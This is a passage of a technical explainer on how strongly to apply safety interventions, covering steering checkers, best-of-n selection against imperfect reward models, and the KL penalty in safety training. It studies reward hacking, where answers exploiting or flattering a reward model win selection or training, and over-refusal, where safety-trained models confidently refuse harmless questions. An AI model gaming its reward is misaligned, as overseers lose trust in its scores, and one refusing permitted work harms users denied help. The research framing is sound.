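The published results may show a milder version of this. At a coefficient of 7, six of the eight groups scored above 65 percent and two stayed near zero. A simple average of the eight group scores would be at least 59 percent, higher than the reported 53.0. The filter probably discarded more answers from the groups where steering seemed to work, which gave the two failing groups more weight. Reporting the share of *all* answers that are both genuine and obedient would avoid the problem.

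The checkers can also misjudge fluent answers. In one test, the system prompt required the present tense, but the user asked how to save money on a tight budget and demanded an answer in the past tense. Without steering, the model answered in the past tense. At a steering coefficient of 5, it wrote "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued in the same hopeless way. This answer is in the future tense and gives no advice, but the checker counted it as present tense and therefore as obeying the system prompt.

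A filter for loops and refusals would probably let this answer through. The answer belongs to a group with a reported genuine compliance of 95 percent at a coefficient of 7, and some of the group's other successes may have the same flaw. Five other groups also scored above 65 percent, so this error can't explain the whole improvement. Balp-Straffon and colleagues recommend checking directly for present-tense verbs.

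In another example, the system prompt required the answer to begin with "Hello" and the user wanted "Greetings". The unsteered model began with "Greetings" and explained photosynthesis in about 400 words. The steered model began with "Hello", wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation, and then gave a much shorter explanation. The checker tested only the greeting, so it recorded a success.

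## Selecting harder on an imperfect reward model

The automatic checkers in the last section graded answers the model had already given, so a wrong grade distorted the results without changing any answer. In best-of-n selection, the reward model scores n answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, so a wrong score can change what the user reads.

The language model doesn't change, so every candidate is an answer it could have given anyway. Raising n makes the selection stricter, which favors answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

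If all of a model's answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score among 10 candidates is too high by 1.5 points on average. The average error rises to 2.5 points with 100 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

The answer a reward model scores highest can be overrated and still be good. Some scoring errors don't even affect which answer is selected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every answer's true reward. Its scores are always wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no harm. True reward falls only when the overrated answers are worse than the ones they displace.

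### A large model in place of people

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this decline. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

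With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

It is about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. These curves fit the gold scores, with the starting model's score set to zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

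The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 1.5, or about 25 candidates, and return to zero at d = 3, or about 22,000 candidates. The score falls slowly as candidates are added because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

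Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it gives an infinite slope at the start. Distances from the starting model aren't comparable between the two methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further for the same improvement.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. (The researchers also varied the KL penalty, which the next section covers.)

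The gold model's scores are also imperfect. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, the proxy score was highest for a sentence about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was highest for a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, but this one shows that the gold score and human judgment can peak at different numbers of candidates.

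### A worked example

Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true reward equals the proxy score up to 0.9 but is zero above that. The top tenth might be useless answers that the reward model scores highly because they flatter the user skillfully.

The highest of n scores is below x only if all n scores are, which has probability xⁿ. The winning score therefore has density nxⁿ⁻¹, and the expected true reward is

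∫₀^0.9 x · nxⁿ⁻¹ dx = n/(n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹

| n | Average proxy score of the winner | Chance that the winner is in the top tenth | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 19% | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 27% | **0.492** |
| 4 | 0.800 | 34% | 0.472 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 65% | 0.285 |

At first, the program mostly replaces poor answers with better ones. After n = 3, it increasingly replaces good answers with worthless ones, and by n = 10 the result is worse than a random answer. The proxy score rises throughout. This is a reversal as the first section defines it.

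Where the peak falls depends on how much of the top range is bad. If true reward dropped to zero only above 0.99, n = 9 and n = 10 would tie for the peak, at 0.814. If it dropped to zero above 0.75, best-of-2 would be no better than a random answer, and larger n would be worse.

### When there is only one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that curves like this have a simple shape. Their theorem covers any selection method with a strength setting that meets two conditions:

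- For any two proxy scores, raising the strength makes the higher one more likely relative to the lower one.
- When the strength rises slightly, the proportional change in a score's probability is larger for higher scores, and it varies continuously with the score.

Best-of-n meets both conditions. Its proportional change is 1/n + ln x, which increases with x. By the theorem, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or has exactly one turning point.

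As printed, the theorem allows any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.63 again at n = 100, so the curve rises, falls and then rises again.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that holds. Rank a model's answers by proxy score and plot the average true reward at each rank. The best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than this plot. The conclusion of the 2025 theorem is therefore correct for best-of-n when the plot turns at most once, which allows four patterns:

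| True reward from the lowest to the highest proxy scores | Pattern as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Rises | Steady improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking: true reward improves, then declines |
| Falls, then rises | "Reward grokking": true reward declines, then improves |
| Falls | Immediate decline |

The third pattern could arise if a reward model scores long answers higher, and the long answers are either padded or excellent. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of answers are short, honest and worth 1, the next 40% are padded and worth 0, and the top 10% are excellent and worth 1. Expected true reward is 0.60 at n = 1, 0.44 at n = 2, 0.40 at n = 3, 0.41 at n = 4 and 0.65 at n = 10. A developer who stopped testing at n = 4 would wrongly conclude that selection only lowers true reward.

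A turning point can also lie below n = 1, where nobody can observe it. A curve that rises and then falls may therefore show only the decline in practice.

### Which errors cause a decline

Ordinary random noise is not enough. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then predicts an extra

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

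points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real, and true reward keeps rising. Since their own curves fell, they suspect that strong selection finds unusual answers, unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy is less reliable.

Gui and colleagues extend this analysis to other kinds of error, assuming that true reward has a maximum and a minimum. With independent, normally distributed errors, true reward approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often than normal ones, it levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, it eventually returns to that of a random answer, because an extremely high score then almost always comes from a huge error. If errors are largest for the worst answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection.

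*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple formula for problems with right and wrong answers. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then falls when wrong answers have a lower average score but a wider spread. The turnover comes at roughly

n ≈ exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

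If right answers score an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the turnover is at about n = 7. If right answers averaged 2 instead, it would be at about n = 3,000. The formula estimates when the best wrong answer's score reaches the best right answer's, so the actual peak will differ somewhat.

Declines have been rare in recent tests on real tasks. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, and found declines only in code generation. However, the data had only 32 answers per prompt, so a curve still rising at that point could fall with more answers.

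Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1 percent, but that 1 percent has very little effect on a reward model's average accuracy. A reward model can therefore do well on an ordinary benchmark and still be unsafe to use with a large n.

In a separate experiment, the researchers generated 256 answers to each of 500 math problems and used reward models to pick the best of n answers. With normal inputs, no reward model showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as n increased. When the researchers hid the questions from a reward model called Tulu, accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by about 6 points by n = 256.

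### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the algorithm proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the turning point from a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, scaled from 0 to 1, and looks for the n at which the slope of expected true reward is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r(u) is the true reward at rank u. In the worked example, the solution is n ≈ 2.62, which rounds to the correct answer of 3.

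HedgeTune needs true scores, but not the language model's weights or probabilities. The researchers suggest obtaining the scores once, from a language model judge or from a better reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The scores have to cover the top of the proxy's range. Of 100 labeled answers, only about one will be in the top 1 percent, too few to reveal a problem there.

The equation's solution can also be a trough rather than a peak. With the short, padded and excellent answers, the solution is n ≈ 3.2, close to the worst possible choice. A developer should compare the true reward at the solution with the true reward on either side of it.

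HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Changing λ therefore adjusts the strength of selection without changing the number of candidates.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They made the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

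In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, they could find the peak, and tuned soft best-of-n matched it. Where the proxy consistently ran counter to true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, meaning no selection. This confirms that tuning works when true scores are plentiful, but few developers will have that many.

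Soft selection helped robots less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on 60 cases with 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the overall benefit was modest.

### Selecting pessimistically

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that best-of-n has a design flaw because n does two jobs. More candidates make it more likely that a good answer is available, but they also make selection stricter. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the researchers bound the shortfall from an ideal model by

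C/n + ε√n

where C is larger when the model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error. The first term falls with n and the second rises, so the best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). A reward model with one eighth of the error would justify about four times as many candidates.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can help. It multiplies each answer's usual probability by

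max(0, (score − t)/c)

where c sets the degree of caution and the program chooses t so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example with c = 0.5, t is zero and the multiplier is twice the score. The highest-scoring answers therefore become at most twice as likely, whereas best-of-n makes them up to n times as likely. With many candidates, expected true reward settles at 0.486, the same as for best-of-2. With c = 0.25 it settles at 0.514, higher than best-of-n reaches at any n.

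For any fixed c, the proxy score also stops rising beyond a certain point. The researchers prove that the true reward then stays above a guaranteed level no matter how many candidates the program draws, though it can still fall toward that level from a higher early value.

They tested the method on GSM8K with Phi-3 Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model without selection, with margins of about 1 point.

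| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n, n = 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. On MMLU and a harder math test, pessimistic selection usually had the higher average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored pessimism, because the researchers used the best value of c while fixing n at 8,192. The results show that pessimism protects against an excessive n, but not that it beats a well-chosen n.

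A smaller n may lower answer quality only slightly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes another pessimistic method, shows that when true quality is normally distributed, even a perfect selection rule gains at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations on average over a random answer. The exact average gain is 2.5 standard deviations at n = 100 and 3.2 at n = 1,000, so ten times as many candidates add only 0.7.

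### Is best-of-n optimal after all?

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n, the simpler method. The 2025 analysis, which Block also worked on, measured average true reward and found that best-of-n could fall short of the optimum even with the best choice of n. The new paper instead uses win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better than a random one from the original model, with ties counting as half.

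It also measures the reward model's error differently, by how often the model misranks a pair of typical answers. Developers usually train reward models on such comparisons, and best-of-n uses only the ranking. Sriraman and Block prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the best possible worst-case guarantee up to a logarithmic factor.

The two results are compatible because average reward depends on how much better or worse an answer is, while win rate depends only on which answer is better. This can make win rate a poor measure of safety, because a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one.

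A win rate can also peak and then fall as n grows. In the worked example, it rises from 50 percent at n = 1 to 58 percent at n = 3, then drops to 35 percent at n = 10. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that ranks the candidates by proxy score and picks one at random from the top 1/M, so adding more candidates doesn't keep making selection stricter.

In the worked example with M = 2, the program picks from the top half. Expected true reward is 0.486 with two candidates and 0.512 with four, and it approaches 0.56 as more are added. With M = 10, it falls from 0.285 with ten candidates toward zero as more are added, because the proxy fails in the top tenth. The variant's guarantee doesn't get worse with more candidates, but a badly chosen M can make it useless. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers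 can tune n.

### Best-of-n behind a safety filter

Developers may try to avoid harmful winners by removing unsafe candidates before selection. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can fail. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe answer. The program then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of them is among the candidates, with probability

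1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 1 percent for a single answer, 63 percent for n = 100 and 99 percent for n = 500. The filter makes few mistakes, but selecting from more answers makes it more likely that one of those mistakes is chosen.

In language-model experiments, Wachi and colleagues separated the probability that an unsafe answer passes the filter from the probability that it then outscores every safe one. The second probability grew with n, the number of answers sampled, and drove the increase in unsafe results. Pessimistic selection limits this growth, but it doesn't identify which answers the filter wrongly let through, and with some reward models it was no safer than ordinary best-of-n.

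## The KL penalty in safety training

Pessimistic selection limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. Reinforcement learning needs a similar limit because it changes the language model itself and can move it much further from its starting point. The usual limit is the KL penalty, and increasing its weight, β, weakens training.

### The objective and its solution

For a request x, the objective from the first section becomes

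average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer drawn from the model π, r(x, y) is its reward, and π₀ is the starting model. The model that maximizes this has a simple form:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To check that nothing does better, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

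β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so the maximum is at π\*. The formula for π\* is the same as the one for steered tokens in the simplified model, with 1/β in place of α and rewards in place of slopes.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a dangerous request, one safe and one unsafe. The safe answer starts with a probability of 20 percent, and its reward is 1 point higher than the unsafe answer's.

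| β | Factor applied to the odds of the safe answer | Final probability of the safe answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 22% | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

As β grows, the model stays closer to where it started, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from one project therefore means little in another that scales its rewards differently.

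A real training program can't list every possible answer, so it samples some and estimates the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a token as β times the difference between its log-probability under the current model and under the starting model. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.5, the penalty is β × 1.61. The reward normally comes only at the end of the answer.

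The program calculates the penalty only on requests in the training data. If that data consists of mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in the model's response to a request about explosives. A larger β may still protect refusals, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Unsafe starting models and faulty rewards

The penalty grows with distance from the starting model, whether that model is good or bad, so a strong penalty preserves unsafe behavior as well as safe behavior. If the safe answer in the example had started at 0.1 percent instead of 20 percent, β = 1 would raise it only to 0.27 percent. Raising it to 50 percent would require lowering β to about 0.14, compared with about 0.72 when the answer starts at 20 percent.

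If an answer's starting probability is exactly zero, no reward can raise it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models rarely give a token a probability of zero, but a whole answer can still be extremely improbable. A program that learns from sampled answers would almost never draw such an answer, so it would almost never have the chance to reward it.

A faulty reward creates the opposite need. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 30 percent of the time, a mediocre one 69.9 percent of the time, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model 0.1 percent of the time. The rewards for these answers are 1, 0 and 2, respectively.

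| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 54% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

As β decreases, true reward rises and then falls, as it does in best-of-n selection. The exploit starts 300 times rarer than the good answer, but its odds relative to the good answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β), and below about β = 0.3 it gains faster than the good answer can. A developer could easily miss the peak by trying only β = 10, 1 and 0.1. They would choose 1 and get the good answer 54 percent of the time, when 85 percent was possible.

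A small β is therefore better when the starting model is unsafe, and a large β is better when the reward is unreliable. A team with both problems can't fix them by adjusting β alone.

### A sweep of β in safety training

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, varied β while training a model to resist jailbreaks. Their reward needs no human labels or reward model. An answer gets a higher reward when the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, is lower on average across the answer.

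This works because models that have already had safety training tend to be more confident when they refuse than when they comply. In Llama 3.1 8B, answers to jailbreaks had an average entropy of 0.48 when they were safe and 1.16 when they were harmful. The program draws four answers to each prompt and reinforces those that are more confident than the group's average. Training with a random reward instead hardly changed resistance to attacks, so the effect doesn't come from extra training alone.

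The attack test combined 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreak methods. The researchers measured general ability with BBH, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| β | Attacks resisted | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 70.9 | 59.1 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | down 5.6 points | down 3.7 points |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 71.3 | 61.0 |
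| 0.005 | 98.3% | **71.6** | **61.3** |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | below the peak | below the peak |

Shen and colleagues trained four models and don't say which one they used in the sweep. It is almost certainly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because that model also resisted 99.1 percent of attacks in the main results, where β was 0.001. The other three models resisted 98.7, 99.9 and 100 percent.

General ability peaks at β = 0.005, while resistance to attacks improves at every step as β gets smaller and training gets stronger. Lowering β below 0.005 therefore trades general ability for resistance. Broken output probably doesn't explain the 99.7 percent, because a model that writes gibberish would lose far more than 3.7 points on programming problems.

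The HumanEval score is nearly flat near its peak. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the difference between β = 0.001 and β = 0.005 is about half a problem. The drop at β = 0.0001 is more convincing, although the researchers don't say whether they measured it from the original model or from a better setting. But β = 0.0001 also reduces successful attacks to 3 per 1,000, compared with 17 at β = 0.005 and 64 at β = 0.01.

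These values of β are far smaller than those in the worked examples. The training method rescales rewards within each group of answers, so two answers typically differ by about 1 point. With β = 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds of the better answer by e¹⁰⁰, and with β = 0.0001, by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If training had run to completion, all four settings would probably have produced nearly the same extreme model. The reported models were trained for only 30 steps, so the sweep mostly compares how far each one had moved by then.

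The number of training steps therefore also controls the strength of the intervention, and it had a similar effect. Beyond 30 steps, resistance to attacks improved only marginally, while the risk of refusing harmless requests grew. Scores on a mathematics competition test rose early in training, then declined as the models became more cautious and occasionally refused ordinary questions. All four models showed the best balance at about 20 to 30 steps.

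The reward helps explain these refusals because it measures confidence rather than harm. A confident refusal of a harmless question can score as well as a confident refusal of a dangerous one. Shen and colleagues didn't use a test such as XSTest, so the sweep doesn't show how β affects over-refusal. A model trained with the setting that looks best on reasoning and programming could still refuse too many harmless requests.

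### Safety after later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model again for another purpose, and this can undo some of its safety training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to make safety training survive this. They kept the KL penalty but replaced the average reward with

−λ × log(average of exp(−r/λ))

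which gives extra weight to the worst answers. Suppose half of a model's answers have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0. The ordinary average is 0.5, but with λ = 0.2 this formula gives 0.14. If every answer had a reward of 0.5, both would give 0.5. The formula therefore favors models whose answers are consistently acceptable, and a smaller λ makes it more cautious.

The researchers varied β in this method to control how far safety training could move the model, then fine-tuned each resulting model and measured its safety again. Models trained with a smaller β, which allows a larger KL divergence, were safer after the later fine-tuning. The researchers explain that a strong penalty leaves training too little room to find consistently safe behavior.

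This result is limited to divergences that didn't reduce helpfulness or make the model's answers much less varied. The researchers show it in a plot without a table of numbers, and it concerns their own objective rather than the ordinary one. The result is a good reason to test safety after further fine-tuning before settling on a large β, but it doesn't show that the smallest β is best.

Distance had the opposite effect in fine-tuning after safety training. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on grade-school mathematics, the models became less safe and less helpful as they moved further from their safety-trained versions. Helpfulness had nearly collapsed at a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token. Letting a model move further during safety training can therefore help, even though moving it afterwards does damage.

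Their caution setting, λ, also works best at an intermediate value. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on programming. Before the fine-tuning, all versions solved 72 to 73 percent of a set of mathematics problems. Afterwards, the version trained with the ordinary average solved 42.3 percent. Adding caution raised this to 61.0 percent at λ = 4 and 64.5 percent at λ = 2, but the score was only 53.6 to 59.3 percent at λ = 0.5 and below. The margins of error were 2 to 4 points, so the decline is probably real, and it affects the mathematical ability that the method is meant to protect.

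### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Researchers disagree about what the penalty contributes. Gao and colleagues tested it in the setup from the last section, where a large reward model stands in for human judgment. They trained a language model with several values of β. A larger β made the model settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty.

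If so, choosing β amounts to choosing where to stop on a fixed curve. In their formula for reinforcement learning, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d, the square root of the KL divergence, is about 7.4. A penalty that holds the model at d = 4 gives a score of 1.29, and in a run that continues to d = 20, the score falls back almost to zero. A developer could reach the peak just as well by training without a penalty, saving copies of the model during training, and keeping the best one.

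The penalty also made proxy scores more misleading. At a given distance, the penalized models had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the finding may depend heavily on training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the model, so even their runs with β = 0 were somewhat constrained.

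The results from *Safety Instincts* fit this account fairly well. Lowering β and training for longer each made the model a little more resistant to attacks but less useful, and Shen and colleagues suggest either stopping early or choosing a suitable β. However, they didn't compare models at equal distances, which a real test would require.

### Is distance the wrong thing to limit?

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty is wrong to limit distance from the language model's starting point. A reward model is most reliable on answers that resemble its training data, and these are not necessarily close to that starting point. The penalty can therefore rule out good answers that the reward model would score correctly, while allowing nearby ones that it scores wrongly.

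To test this, the researchers collected answers generated throughout reinforcement learning and trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They called an answer unsupported if it contained any token that this model ruled out. They then paired each answer with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. The two agreed on 75.9 percent of pairs with supported answers but only 58.1 percent of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50 percent by chance.

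Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, and by then training had favored answers that the proxy overrates, so some of the disagreement could come from that selection.

Their alternative gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the others unchanged. In their experiments, the gold score kept rising at distances where the scores of models trained with various KL penalties had already begun to fall. This conflicts with the idea of a single fixed curve, because the gold score depended on the direction the model moved as well as the distance. But the gold standard was again a reward model, and human preferences are less consistent.

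Safety training gives another reason to doubt distance as a measure. In the two-answer example, going from 20 percent safe answers to nearly 100 percent produces a KL divergence of only 1.61. A change in writing style that adds 0.1 per token would produce a divergence of 30 over a 300-token answer, even if it had no effect on safety. Switching a model from refusing 99.9 percent of the time to complying every time would produce a divergence of only 6.9.

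*Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports a case in Llama 2 7B where the method that changed the model more left it less safe. One competing method moved the model a KL divergence of 2.69 from its starting point, and 78.6 percent of the model's answers were harmless. The paper's own method, which sets a separate requirement for each training example, moved it by only 0.15, and 96.6 percent were harmless.

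Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the explicit penalty and change the reward instead. For each reward function close to the learned one, they consider how far a model falls short of the best model for that function. Training minimizes the largest shortfall. Their method's gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods.

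A more pessimistic version, which maximized the worst possible reward, reached only 0.79, so too much caution about the reward model led to a worse result than ordinary training. These figures are the peak of each run, though, and a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Training reasoning models without it

Several recent methods for training models to reason leave out the KL penalty. Their rewards usually come from checking a final answer or running a program, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The penalty would also discourage the long chains of reasoning these models have to learn, because the starting model would rarely write them. The popular training method DAPO has no KL penalty, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with a small one (β = 0.001).

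Training for too long can reduce accuracy even when answers can be checked. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its accuracy on competition problems was about to fall, then continued with different KL penalties. When they penalized distance from this best version with a weight (β) of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy improved briefly and then fell. With β = 1, it stayed steady but stopped improving. Penalizing distance from the weaker original model made performance deteriorate quickly.

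One explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty discourages a model from writing what the reference model wouldn't, but hardly discourages it from dropping what the reference model would write. Suppose the reference model uses four methods of solving a problem equally often, and training reduces three of them to 0.1 percent each. The usual penalty, KL(new ‖ reference), is 1.36. If the three methods fall to 0.001 percent each, it rises only to 1.39, while the divergence in the other direction, KL(reference ‖ new), rises from 3.8 to 7.2.

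In Huang and colleagues' experiments, raising β reduced the first divergence much more than the second. A safety team could face the same problem if a model kept one stock refusal and lost its more helpful ways of declining, although the experiments covered only mathematics.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained a small Llama model on dialogue and programming. With a fixed KL penalty, reward leveled off early. Without any constraint, it rose and then collapsed as the answers became incoherent. In their alternative, the starting model makes small corrections to each new answer and training uses the corrected version, so the method has little effect on answers that need no correction. It reached higher rewards than the other two approaches, but the dialogue reward came from a learned reward model, so the dialogue gain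 could include over-optimization.

Dropping the penalty can also make a model less truthful. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with and without the penalty. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right (lower is better).

| Model | MATH accuracy | TruthfulQA score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
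| Before training | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| With the penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| Without the penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The penalty halved the improvement in mathematics but preserved nearly all of the model's truthfulness. A team that tested only mathematics would conclude that the penalty was only harmful. Li and colleagues blame the form of the reward, which treats every token in a correct solution as good and every token in a wrong one as bad. The model therefore also learns from faulty steps in solutions that happened to reach the right answer.

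They propose measuring divergence from a mixture of the current and starting models, which limits the penalty for making a token more likely. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.9, the ordinary penalty is β × 9.1. With a mixture that is 80 percent current model, it is β × 0.22. In their tests, models trained this way were about as good at math as models trained without a penalty, and their truthfulness and calibration returned to about their original levels.

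Another compromise, described in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to periodically replace the reference model with the current model. This prevents sudden jumps but doesn't limit how far the model can move in total. If training reaches the ideal solution before each replacement, every round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), so k rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/k. In the two-answer example, ten rounds at β = 1 would raise the safe answer's probability from 20 to 99.98 percent, the same as one round at β = 0.1. If the reward mistakenly favored the unsafe answer by 1 point, the same ten rounds would reduce the safe answer's probability to about 0.001 percent.

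## Training models to refuse

A KL penalty limits how far any kind of training moves a model. In refusal training, developers also choose how many refusals to show the model and how heavily to penalize unsafe answers. Raising either tends to make the model refuse more harmless requests too, as clamping a refusal feature did in Phi-3 Mini.

### Examples and penalties

Fine-tuning a model on refusals raises the probability of each token in those refusals. The training examples often don't explain why a request was dangerous, so the model has to learn this from how the refused requests differ from those that get ordinary answers.

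In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each answer, and the strength is the penalty for an unsafe one. Suppose an answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, an answer to a harmful request loses λ points, and a refusal earns 0. If the model can't tell which kind of request it has, and the probability of harm is q, answering earns an average of

(1 − q) − λq

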